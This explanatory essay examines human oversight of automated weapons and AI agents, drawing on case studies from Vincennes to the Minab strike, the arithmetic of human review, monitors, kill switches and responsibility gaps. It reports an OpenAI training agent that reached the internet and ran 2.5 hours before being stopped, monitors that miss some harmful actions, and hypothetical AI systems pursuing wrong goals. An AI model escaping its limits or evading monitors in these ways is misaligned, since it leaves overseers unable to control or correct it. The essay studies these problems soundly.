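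The road was dark, but the NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or at least hit her at a lower speed. The operator was looking down at a phone streaming a television programme. She looked up about a second before the crash and did not brake until after the impact.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash. It also blamed Uber for assessing risks poorly, supervising its operators badly and doing too little about their complacency. Uber relied on operators as the main safeguard against software it knew was unfinished, but it had recently cut the number in each car from two to one, and managers rarely watched the recordings that would have shown operators using their phones.

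### Lavender and the target lists in Gaza

In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine and Local Call that Israel's army had used an AI system called Lavender to mark people in Gaza as suspected militants. His sources were six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war. They said Lavender had at one point marked as many as 37,000 people, based on patterns in surveillance data. The army allegedly approved its use after checking a sample and finding the system about 90 per cent accurate.

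One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike. He mostly checked that the person was a man, because the armed groups have no women in their military wings. That check can catch a woman the software marked by mistake, but not a policeman, an aid worker or a man who now has a militant's old phone. At 20 seconds each, one person could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. If 10 per cent of the names were wrong, the list would contain 3,700 mistakes.

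The officers also said commanders kept pressing them for more targets. In the early weeks, they said, the army allowed strikes on junior militants even when it expected each strike to kill 15 or 20 civilians. Such a rule permits many civilian deaths even when the software identifies the target correctly.

The army denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people to attack, and said analysts must independently verify that each target is lawful. This conflicts with the officers' account of what Lavender does, but not necessarily with their account of the review, because the army could require independent verification and officers could still spend only 20 seconds on it. No independent inquiry has had access to the system or its records, so the only evidence for the reported times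 and error rate is what a few officers have said.

### The school in Minab, 2026

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a missile strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults killed, according to Egypt Independent, while a UN mission counted 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The school stood beside a Revolutionary Guard compound. Satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, and the school had its own website.

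The United States has not formally accepted responsibility, although a preliminary military assessment found it at fault, Michigan Public (2026) reported in March. Investigators sent their findings to US Central Command in April. In October, DeCamp's *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that officials would withhold the findings until after the November elections. The findings were still unpublished on 26 November, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026).

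The rest depends largely on what officials have told reporters. Two sources told Reuters (2026) that the people who prepared the target appeared to have used out-of-date intelligence. Three sources told CNN that colleagues, for the sake of "expediency", had ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The warnings appeared in the software used to develop targets. According to a Los Angeles Times report relayed by The Decoder, an analyst had recorded the school in a note, but strike planners missed it because the military's databases were not connected.

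The main targeting software was Palantir's Maven Smart System. According to the Pentagon's digital and AI chief, cited in the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Maven combined radar signals, images and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield and proposed which unit should strike a target and how. It also used Anthropic's Claude. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude works with Maven to identify points of interest but does not directly create targets.

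Nobody has established what either program did with the school. In March, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cited former officials who thought the compound probably came from a target list people had compiled over decades. Reviewers would normally have looked at the compound again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike. If they had no older satellite images to compare with current ones, they would have seen little reason for doubt.

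Later accounts give software a larger role. According to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026), Pentagon investigators found that reliance on AI-assisted targeting had contributed, along with the old intelligence. EconoTimes says Bloomberg reported that Maven recommended the site. These accounts and Albergotti's can both be true if people entered the wrong information years ago and Maven later used it to recommend the site. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) similarly argues that AI amplifies existing failures even if it did not create the faulty intelligence.

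Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike. Neither statement rules out that the software contributed, and without records from the targeting process, a supplier not knowing what its product did is not evidence either way.

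It is also unclear how long anyone spent reviewing the site. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. But many people worked in parallel and had prepared some targets long before, so this rate doesn't show how long each review took.

American forces had made serious targeting mistakes before this strike, when no one could have blamed Claude. In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof (2026) recalls the 2015 American attack on a medical facility in Afghanistan, which killed at least 42 people, and a 2021 strike that killed ten civilians, seven of them children. Michigan Public reports that the Pentagon had also greatly reduced the office that Congress created to prevent such mistakes.

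### Weapons that reportedly chose their own targets

In all five cases, someone could have intervened before the harm, at least in principle. There is much less evidence about weapons that select and attack targets without anyone's approval, except for long-established defences against incoming missiles.

A UN panel of experts on Libya reported in March 2021 that forces allied with the government in Tripoli had pursued retreating fighters a year earlier with drones and "lethal autonomous weapons systems". It named the Turkish-made Kargu-2, a small loitering munition, and said the weapons could attack without a data link to an operator. The panel did not say that a Kargu-2 had chosen its own target in a particular attack, or that one had killed anybody, though many newspapers described this as the first time a robot had hunted people by itself. The maker, STM, said the drone attacks only after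 an operator has selected the target.

In Ukraine, both sides use drones that lock on to a target and continue towards it after jamming cuts the radio link. A pilot normally chooses the target, so these drones are not autonomous weapons in the sense used here. In 2023 the Ukrainian company Saker told New Scientist that its drones had carried out a small number of attacks on Russian vehicles without a human operator. In 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence said that a Russian drone called the V2U could search for and select targets by itself. Saker had a product to sell, and Ukraine was describing an enemy's weapon, though it had examined captured drones. Wreckage can show that a drone had recognition software, but the damage to a target doesn't show whether a pilot or the software chose it.

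Some developers doubt that full autonomy is useful yet. In *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026), a Ukrainian drone maker says that automatic targeting finds fewer than half of the targets because the rest are camouflaged. The article also cites Pentagon figures from 2024 showing that Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. Maven's rate fell below 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility. Recognition software has probably improved since then, but the gap is a reason to test it in both good and bad conditions.

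### Why the people in charge did not prevent the harm

The table sorts the failures in the five cases. The entries for Lavender and Minab rest on press reports.

| Case | Missing information | Time available | Misplaced trust | Poor interface | Pressure from above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vincennes | The aircraft's identity | Under a minute for the final decision | In colleagues' reports | No altitude on the large screens | None identified |
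| Patriot and the Tornado | No identification signal, few links to other units | About a minute | In the software's classification | Displays poorly suited to crowded skies | Training to react fast |
| Uber | Little, for an attentive operator | Several seconds | In the car | Alarm 0.2 seconds before impact | Employer removed the second operator |
| Lavender | Reasons for marking each person | About 20 seconds | In the list | Unknown | Demands for more targets |
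| Minab | That the site was a school | Unknown for each target | In old intelligence | Unconnected databases | Warnings ignored for speed |

Lack of time only partly explains these failures. The Patriot crew would probably have done better with another minute, because the Tornado would have turned. But planners had apparently known of the compound in Minab for years, and more time with the same outdated file would not have shown them that it contained a school. The reviewers needed a reason to doubt the file, or a connection to the database that held the note.

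Every case in the table involves misplaced trust, though not always in a machine. The automation bias measured in the oversight experiments best fits the Patriot crews and the operator in Tempe. The Vincennes crew made nearly the opposite mistake, ignoring accurate computer data and believing an excited colleague. Training people to be more sceptical of computers would not have helped on that ship and might have made things worse. A habit of checking any alarming report against a second, independent source could have helped in both kinds of case.

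Of these failures, pressure from commanders is the hardest for a reviewer to correct, because commanders decide how many targets a shift must produce. A reviewer who delays a strike to make a phone call may be doing the job properly and still fall behind.

### When a person's judgement prevented harm

The best-known success is Stanislav Petrov's decision in September 1983, when a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. Petrov, the officer on duty, had only minutes to report to his superiors, and told them it was a false alarm. He reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, and ground radar had not confirmed the launch. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight on clouds for rocket exhaust.

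Petrov had some of what the people in the other cases lacked, including a second source of data and a general understanding of what a real attack would look like. He was also lucky, by his own account, and could not be certain he was right.

Less dramatic successes are probably common. Military experts told Albergotti that reviewers remove a site from the American target list if they recognise it as a school, but armed forces do not publish how often this happens. Captain Rogers also showed good judgement when he decided to wait at 20 miles. If his officers had used the extra time to check the altitude, his decision might now be a famous example of successful human control.

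### What case reports cannot show

Inquiries, like the incident reports on AI agents, leave out the errors that supervisors caught. Suppose a system makes 100 dangerous errors and its supervisors stop 95 of them. Investigators will examine the other five and find a failed supervisor in each. If the supervisors had stopped only five, investigators would have 95 cases to examine, but each report might read much the same. The Trump administration says that American forces have carried out 11,000 strikes in Iran, according to Dataconomy, but nobody outside the military can count how many planned strikes a reviewer cancelled, or how many of the rest hit the wrong place.

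Case reports also rarely show what would have happened with more or less automation. A computer that relied on the altitude data might have spared Flight 655, or it might have fired because the aircraft was approaching and did not answer. The captain of the Sides identified the airliner with a less advanced radar, but his ship was not in a gunfight. Albergotti argues that AI could have found the school in Minab by examining satellite images more closely or doing a simple internet search. That is plausible, but a fair test would run the software on the whole target list and count both the schools it found and the lawful targets it wrongly flagged.

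## Can people control systems that are faster or more capable than they are?

The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to judge one aircraft. With many machines, people have less time than that, or the machines act in such numbers that nobody could review everything they do. Critics of approval rules conclude that people will soon be unable to approve each action, however well employers train and support them.

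The argument is mostly arithmetic. A person can approve an action only if the time available is longer than the time a careful judgement takes. When actions keep arriving,

reviewers needed = actions per minute × minutes per review

Adding reviewers helps when a system takes too many actions for the existing reviewers to check, as large groups of AI agents do. It doesn't help when there is too little time to review each action, because every reviewer needs the same few seconds. This is the main problem with missile defences. Reviewers also can't help when the machine is out of contact, as a jammed drone is.

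### Missile defence

A ship's radar cannot detect a low-flying missile until it is close, because the horizon hides it. A missile detected 15 kilometres away and flying at twice the speed of sound, about 680 metres a second, reaches the ship in about 22 seconds.

The crew cannot use all of that time. The missile comes within 3 kilometres of the ship about 18 seconds after detection. An interceptor with the same average speed needs about 4 seconds to hit it at that distance, so the ship must fire within about 13 seconds of detection. An officer who takes ten seconds to read the display and decide can just manage this if the radar establishes a track in three seconds or less. If four missiles arrived together, the officer would need 40 seconds to make all four decisions.

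This rules out crew approval only for fast missiles at short range. A missile just below the speed of sound would take about 49 seconds to cover the same distance, and the Iraqi missiles of 2003 took three to four minutes. A crew could let the system fire by itself only at objects approaching at more than 500 metres a second, which excludes airliners, and approve all other shots themselves. Speed is also easier to determine than an aircraft's type, which Patriot's software got wrong. But a radar fault can produce a fast-moving object that does not exist, and some friendly jets can exceed the threshold. The crew must therefore also decide when to switch the automatic mode on and which directions it covers, and they have minutes or hours to do so.

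### Drones that lose their radio link

A small attack drone normally sends video to its pilot by radio and receives steering commands. The link often fails in the last few hundred metres, because jamming is usually strongest near the target it protects and the drone drops behind trees and buildings as it descends. Engineers therefore automate that stretch. The pilot marks a vehicle on the screen, and the software finds the same vehicle in each new picture and steers towards it.

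A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers 500 metres in 18 seconds. The pilot has already chosen the target vehicle and looked at who is nearby, but can't call off the attack during those 18 seconds. Someone on foot could come about 25 metres closer to the vehicle before the drone arrives.

Jamming does not by itself justify letting the drone choose a target. If the software loses sight of the vehicle in smoke, the designers can make the drone disarm itself or let it look for another vehicle. Both designs work without a radio link, but only the second is an autonomous weapon. If the jamming covers a wide area, the pilot's decision can also be out of date by the time the drone arrives, because a drone needs 12 minutes to fly 20 kilometres and the vehicle may have driven into a town by then. Both armies in Ukraine control some drones through a fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming cannot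 affect, although the cable limits the drone's range and can snag.

### Ten thousand AI agents

OpenAI used 10,000 AI agents together on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. If each agent took one action a minute and a reviewer spent ten seconds on each action, the company would need about 1,667 reviewers at any one time, or about 5,000 across three shifts. Ten seconds may be enough to read a command to delete a folder, but not to find out whether anybody still needs the folder. If reviewers spent five minutes on each action, the company would need 50,000 of them working at once.

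Human approval is possible in this case because an agent, unlike an incoming missile, can wait for a reviewer. A company could run only six agents per reviewer, though it would give up most of the speed. The article on Grounded Curiosity proposed running autonomous military systems at human speed if necessary, and any software company willing to accept the slowdown could do the same.

Reviewers who looked at actions one by one would miss some problems no matter how many of them there were. An agent might copy a customer list into a shared folder and, an hour later, give an outside supplier access to that folder. Each step is routine on its own, but together they disclose the list. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) treats checks on single actions as insufficient for models that work for hours or days.

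### How users supervise agents in practice

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions with the company's models. Many involved Claude Code, an agent for programmers that by default asks the user to approve each action. People who had used it fewer than 50 times turned off all approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions. By their 750th session, users did so in more than 40 per cent.

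Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for newcomers. A turn is the stretch of work between a request and the moment the agent stops. Half of all turns lasted less than about 45 seconds, but the longest one in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

Experienced users may be watching the agent instead of approving each action, as Anthropic infers, but they may also be attempting harder tasks, which need more correction. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or a correction (32 per cent), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17 per cent). The figures show that many users pay attention, but they don't measure how many harmful actions users miss. Programmers can also test an agent's work by running it, which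 lawyers and doctors usually cannot do.

Users who keep manual approval on rarely refuse a request. According to gu-log (2026), a blog that summarised an Anthropic engineering post, they approve 93 per cent of requests, which makes manual approval "security theater in practice". The percentage alone doesn't prove this, because users would approve just as many if 93 of every 100 requests were harmless and they correctly refused the other seven. Yan's experiment, in which people approved many actions they had never asked for, is better evidence of careless approval. The newsletter Resilient Cyber also puts less weight on the 93 per cent than on how users' habits change with experience.

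People supervise less as tasks become more complex. Anthropic studied software that other companies had built on its models, and found some human involvement in 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks and 67 per cent on the most complex. Both figures are probably too high, because Claude classified the actions and sometimes detected a human where there was none. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, partly compensated by stopping to ask questions more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On the most complex tasks it also asked more often than users interrupted it, though it may not have asked at the right moments.

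Anthropic argues that laws should consider whether people can monitor an agent and intervene, rather than require them to approve every action. The company sells agents and would benefit from such a rule, but the arithmetic supports its argument. A law could also require approval only for the actions that matter most. Anthropic classified 0.8 per cent of actions, such as sending an email to a customer, as irreversible. If the same share applied to the 10,000 agents, reviewers would see 80 actions a minute instead of 10,000. Fourteen people could check them if each action took ten seconds, or 80 people if each took a minute. Sorting the actions correctly is difficult. For example, reading a private file changes nothing on the computer, but nobody can undo the disclosure.

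### Limits in advance and a way to stop

The main reply to the argument from speed is that people can control a fast system without approving its actions. They keep a reliable way to halt it, and they limit its task, where it works, how long it runs and what it can access. These limits hold even if nobody reacts in time. The ICRC's proposed limits on autonomous weapons rest on the same idea.

A wholesaler might let an agent prepare invoices, give it access to the order records but not the bank account, and end its session at six every evening. The agent could still get an invoice wrong, but it couldn't pay anyone. Limits on access tend to work better than lists of forbidden actions, because a more capable agent will find more ways to do its task, including some its designers didn't think to forbid. But small limits on individual agents can still allow a large total. If 10,000 agents may each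 spend 20 euros, together they can spend 200,000 euros.

People also need a way to stop a system, because the limits they set won't cover every case. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, combines limits with a way to stop models in development. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, describes three stages. During research, OpenAI keeps its most advanced models off the internet and monitors all their output, because it does not yet trust their training alone to prevent harm. It acknowledges that many actions in training go ahead without a person looking at each one.

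In the second stage, employees use the model in their daily work, where it can reach the internet, internal messages and the company's source code. In the third, the public uses it. OpenAI relies less on isolation in these stages and more on the model's own behaviour, automatic filters and monitoring. It has to loosen its strictest limits before the model can do much useful work.

### The 35-second halt

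OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that can stop any job on the company's research computers. The system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and it also halts output if Control Room itself fails. According to 日本時事新聞, the halt acts on the computers that run the model, so it works even if a researcher has not built a stop function into a program. The delay occurs because those computers store each permission to run for a short time before checking it again. OpenAI is trying to eliminate the delay.

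The 10,000 agents in the example would take about 5,800 actions during the 35 seconds needed to stop them, and deciding to stop them could take much longer. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* that an agent in training at OpenAI reached the internet on 20 September 2026. Monitoring software noticed within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but the agent ran for 2.5 hours. If staff spent most of that time working out what had happened, a faster switch would have saved little time. American lawmakers were calling for AI kill switches that month, but a law that limited only how long the switch takes to work would not cover the time spent deciding to use it.

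OpenAI already had a rule meant to speed up this decision. Under *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published in August, the most serious alerts go to the safety, security and research teams, who should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. If the September alert was in that category, the teams missed the deadline by more than an hour and a half. The rule is still a good one for slow supervisors, because they can stop the system without first proving that something is wrong. It would not suit the ship's crew, who would be hit if they did nothing for 30 minutes.

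Automated detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every word fragment it produces and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. Together, they use roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the work they monitor. People look only at the alerts. If the detectors flagged one action in 10,000, the agents in the example would produce one alert a minute, and at 30 minutes per alert the company would need 30 people to investigate them. That is far fewer than 1,667, but those people would never see what the detectors missed.

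Anthropic has taken a similar approach with Claude Code's auto mode, in which a second AI model reviews the agent's actions instead of the user. The programmer Simon Willison considers this better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps, but he points out that it would have failed to prevent the action in 11 per cent of cases. Stopping any system also depends on it not resisting.

### When the machine has the better judgement

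Speed is a problem even when the supervisor is the better judge. When the machine is the better judge, a further objection to human control is that overriding the machine does harm. Experiments on human review give this objection some support.

The objection is strongest against a supervisor who replaces the machine's answer with her own, and weaker against one who only stops the machine until somebody can check. A pharmacist who wrongly holds back a dose recommended by hospital software might delay the medicine by ten minutes, while missing an error might kill the patient. Stopping can then be worthwhile even if most stops turn out to be unnecessary. But wrongly stopping the machine can also do more harm than missing an error, as it would on a ship under attack.

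A machine can also be better than people at reaching a goal when the goal is wrong. Software might fill a hospital's operating theatres more efficiently than any manager could, but do it by repeatedly postponing long operations on elderly patients. The manager would be right to reject this timetable even though she couldn't produce a more efficient one, because her override corrects the software's goal.

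Finally, somebody has to know that the machine is better. Its accuracy is measured on cases where people could establish the right answer, and there may be few of these if the machine does work that nobody else can do. It may also do much worse in situations unlike those in the test. Supporters of deferring to machines can reply that machines may also get better at understanding people's purposes, which would make overrides increasingly likely to be mistakes. A supervisor would need evidence of this before giving up the power to stop the machine, and collecting that evidence requires people to check the machine's work in the same way. The case for keeping the power to stop the machine is therefore much stronger than the case for letting a less capable person decide in its place.

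OpenAI's Model Spec is its public description of how its models should behave. In March 2026 OpenAI explained that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, not one it wants its models to "pursue autonomously". It wants them to follow a chain of command of instructions from OpenAI, developers and users, even when some people disagree with the result. OpenAI said that if it trained models to obey only the instructions it considered good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

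OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The Spec now has five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation and limiting harm, honesty, human agency and care as the others. Models should serve what people value, subject to human oversight and within boundaries OpenAI sets, and instructions are *ordinarily* the clearest sign of what people value. OpenAI made the change because more capable models need judgement where instructions run out. The change makes models less likely to follow a badly worded order to the letter, but it also leaves them more to interpret, and a person checking their work may find it harder to tell a sensible interpretation from disobedience. OpenAI also has Control Room because its models don't reliably do what the Spec describes.

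### Limiting how far AI exceeds people

A different response is to stop the capability gap between people and machines from growing faster than people's ability to supervise the machines. On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's abilities grow. Under the proposal, the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do. Altman and Brockman want shared rules so that cautious companies do not fall behind.

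They would measure progress by *perplexity*, as Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed eight days earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). Perplexity measures how well a model that has not yet gone through the later stages of training predicts the next fragment of a text. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as someone choosing between two equally likely fragments. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called the *loss*, and a lower loss means better prediction. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) puts OpenAI's loss at about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and says that models began to solve open mathematical problems once the loss fell to about 0.76. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1.

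Jared Kaplan, a cofounder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December with his company's figures and two objections. One was that each company tests its models on its own private code, so their scores are not comparable. A neutral body could solve this by keeping a secret collection of text and testing every company's models on it.

His other objection, which is harder to meet, is that perplexity measures only the first stage of training, *pretraining*. Companies then use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. According to The Rupture Brief, Kaplan reports that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of capability. A limit on perplexity would treat them as equal. It would also encourage companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks "may be a more dangerous path".

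People don't predict fragments of code as a job, so a model's score also doesn't show how far it exceeds them at persuasion, research or breaking into computers. Pachocki's link between the loss and mathematical results is useful, but it comes from one company's models, and the relationship could change with new training methods. A limit meant to preserve human control would be better based on direct tests of supervision. For example, researchers could plant harmful actions in a model's work and measure how many its monitors and their human supervisors catch.

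Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies observe it, or what would happen to a company that exceeded it. Kaplan's post does raise the possibility of outside evaluators working inside the companies.

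## Who is responsible when an autonomous system causes harm?

A system that acts too fast or too often for anyone to approve each action will sometimes cause harm that nobody chose or foresaw. Some philosophers conclude that nobody is then responsible, while others worry that the nearest employee will get the blame anyway. Courts have to rule in the meantime, and they often decide who pays separately from who is at fault.

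### Matthias on machines that learn

The argument for a responsibility gap goes back to *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004), which starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they can control. Control requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to act on them. Users of an ordinary product learn what to expect from its instructions, so control passes to them. Someone who uses a candle normally and burns down the house is therefore responsible, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes, because nobody expects candles to do that.

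Learning machines upset this arrangement. Matthias imagines a robot pet that changes its gait to save its battery, discovers that galloping works best, and runs into a small child. The manufacturer never programmed it to gallop, and the parents had no reason to expect it. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict and influence it well enough.
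2. A machine that learns in use changes its own rules of behaviour, and has to make mistakes in order to learn.
3. Neither the manufacturer nor the operator can therefore predict or influence some of its actions well enough.
4. Nobody is responsible for those actions.

Matthias does not expect society to give up such machines, so he wants moral and legal ways to deal with the responsibility gap.

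The argument is weakest where it moves from a particular action to a general risk. The manufacturer could not predict the gallop, but it could predict that a robot free to change its gait might adopt a dangerous one. Matthias accepts that a manufacturer may be responsible for selling a machine without warning of its dangers. He denies that knowing how often a machine fails settles who is responsible for a particular failure. But people often blame each other for taking known risks. A driver who passes a school at 80 kilometres an hour can't predict which child will step into the road, but is still to blame for hitting one.

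### Sparrow on weapons

Robert Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007) applies a similar argument to war. In his example, an aircraft controlled by AI bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The system has detected that they are surrendering, but may have calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime, and Sparrow asks who should be tried when an AI controls the aircraft.

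If the programmers warned the army that the machine could attack the wrong targets, the army accepted the risk. More fundamentally, an autonomous machine can make choices that its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. Sparrow thinks blaming the programmers for those choices would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

A commander is responsible for the harm if an autonomous weapon is merely inaccurate, as she would be for a stray artillery shell. But if the weapon selects its own targets, her orders influence its actions without determining them, so any punishment would be for a decision she did not control.

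Sparrow argues that punishing a machine would make sense only if it could suffer, and if we would regret its suffering on learning it was innocent. He compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who are independent enough to escape their officers' control but too immature to be fully responsible for what they do.

His conclusion also assumes that a war can be just only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it. Otherwise, he says, we treat our enemies "like vermin". Requiring a person to approve each attack would avoid the problem for a while, but he expects the speed of battle to push armies to drop the requirement. Even a pilot who makes the final decision may rely on software to label another aircraft as hostile.

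Simpson and Müller (2016) deny that someone must always be to blame when an autonomous system causes harm, according to *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021). They argue that society accepts occasional bridge collapses when everyone took reasonable precautions. They would accept the same for robots if engineers made the risk as low as technology allows and nobody bore an unfair share of it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that nobody has settled what reasonable precautions are for AI, and that engineers should not settle it alone. Courts, for example, have become less willing to let doctors define medical negligence by themselves.

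Santoni de Sio and Mecacci themselves argue that a commander can be to blame if she has enough training to know that a weapon is unpredictable and uses it anyway. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* considers reasons to punish the machine itself. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* rejects the idea that a weapon could make genuine decisions but bear no responsibility for them.

The reply about the commander is the most convincing for today's weapons. Sparrow himself compares them to other long-range weapons that can go astray. His argument applies only to a machine with its own goals, and an army would still have to decide to send even that machine into battle.

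### Four different gaps

Matthias and Sparrow are mainly concerned with blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci distinguish this from three other kinds of responsibility, each of which can also be missing:

- *Culpability* is missing when something goes wrong and everyone involved has a valid excuse.
- *Moral accountability* is missing when people cannot explain their actions to each other, as when a doctor cannot give a patient the reasons for a computer's diagnosis.
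- *Public accountability* is missing when officials cannot explain a decision to citizens, perhaps because a contractor keeps its software secret.
- *Active responsibility* is missing when people who design or use a system do not recognise their duty to prevent harm, or lack the ability or motivation to fulfil it.

Fixing one responsibility gap may not fix another. An insurer can pay an accident victim without anyone explaining what happened. Software that explains its decisions may help investigators after a crash, but it gives the driver no more time to brake. The gaps can also make each other worse, because engineers who expect to escape blame have less reason to be careful.

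These problems predate AI. Large organisations have long produced harm through many small contributions, none of which seems serious enough to blame anyone for. Learning systems add to the problem by making the result harder to predict and explain.

### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish worries that human operators get too much blame for accidents involving technology they had limited control over. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019), she compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The operator absorbs the blame for an accident and so protects the technology's reputation.

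One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that were supplying cooling water because they thought there was too much water in the system. The control room had no direct display of the water level they needed to know, and the reading they used instead was misleading. Managers had also put off repairs to save money. Early news reports nevertheless blamed human error, meaning mistakes by the operators rather than by the people who designed the control room.

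Under US aviation regulations, the pilot in command is directly responsible for the aircraft, even if software flies it for most of the journey. Elish writes that "while control has been effectively distributed, responsibility has not scaled accordingly".

Operators don't always get the blame. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses while displaying to its operators that it had delivered no dose. The harm came to light slowly, and by the time newspapers reported it, investigators had already traced it to the manufacturer. Elish expects operators to take the blame for a system's failure mainly after sudden, highly publicised accidents, when a person at the controls is easier to identify than a design fault.

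Her worry about who gets blamed is compatible with Matthias's worry about who deserves blame. If nobody deserves blame for an accident, anyone who is blamed for it is a scapegoat. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci treat scapegoating and impunity as failures that good design should prevent together.

After the fatal Uber crash in Tempe, prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber but charged the car's operator, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She was partly at fault because she had not been watching the road, but she bore the whole criminal penalty for a failure that Uber's managers had also contributed to.

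### War crimes and the responsibility of states

Criminal law generally requires a guilty mind. A commander who deliberately sends an autonomous weapon against civilians commits a war crime, as she would with any other weapon. It is harder to convict her if she only took the risk that it would harm them. The International Criminal Court's statute normally requires prosecutors to prove that she intended the result or knew it would follow in the ordinary course of events. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness for some unlawful attacks on civilians, so the standard depends partly on the court.

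*Command responsibility* makes superiors guilty of crimes by forces under their effective control if they knew or should have known about the crimes and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. The doctrine punishes commanders for failing to control others, but only when a subordinate has committed a crime. A machine cannot commit one, so the doctrine seems to answer Sparrow only in part. It covers a general whose officer knowingly launches an unlawful attack, but probably not an officer whose weapon malfunctions.

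The same problem arises with ordinary weapons. After a US attack on a hospital in Afghanistan in 2015, the military disciplined 16 people but charged none of them with a crime, because it concluded that nobody had meant to hit a hospital.

Under *state responsibility*, a state answers for what its armed forces do, even if no individual is guilty, and owes compensation if they break the law of war. It cannot escape responsibility because a machine chose the target, since its forces activated the machine. But someone must still show that the state broke a rule. If its forces took all feasible precautions and the weapon failed unexpectedly, the state may owe nothing.

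Victims also have few ways to enforce these duties. Relatives of people killed on Iran Air Flight 655 sued the United States and companies that had helped build the Aegis system, but an American appeals court dismissed the case in 1992 because US law bars such claims when they arise from combat. Iran also brought a case at the International Court of Justice, and in a 1996 settlement the United States agreed to pay 61.8 million dollars to the families of the 248 Iranian victims, without accepting legal liability. Nobody was convicted, and the families received compensation only because a government took up their case.

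### Product liability in the EU

The law can often make the manufacturer of a civilian product pay for harm without proof that anyone was careless. Under a 1985 EU directive, victims need to prove only that the product was defective and that the defect caused them damage. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect.

In 2024 the EU adopted a revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly covers software, including AI. Courts must take into account how a product's ability to keep learning affects its safety. According to the preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm this behaviour causes. The maker of Matthias's robot pet could not escape liability just by showing that the robot had taught itself to gallop.

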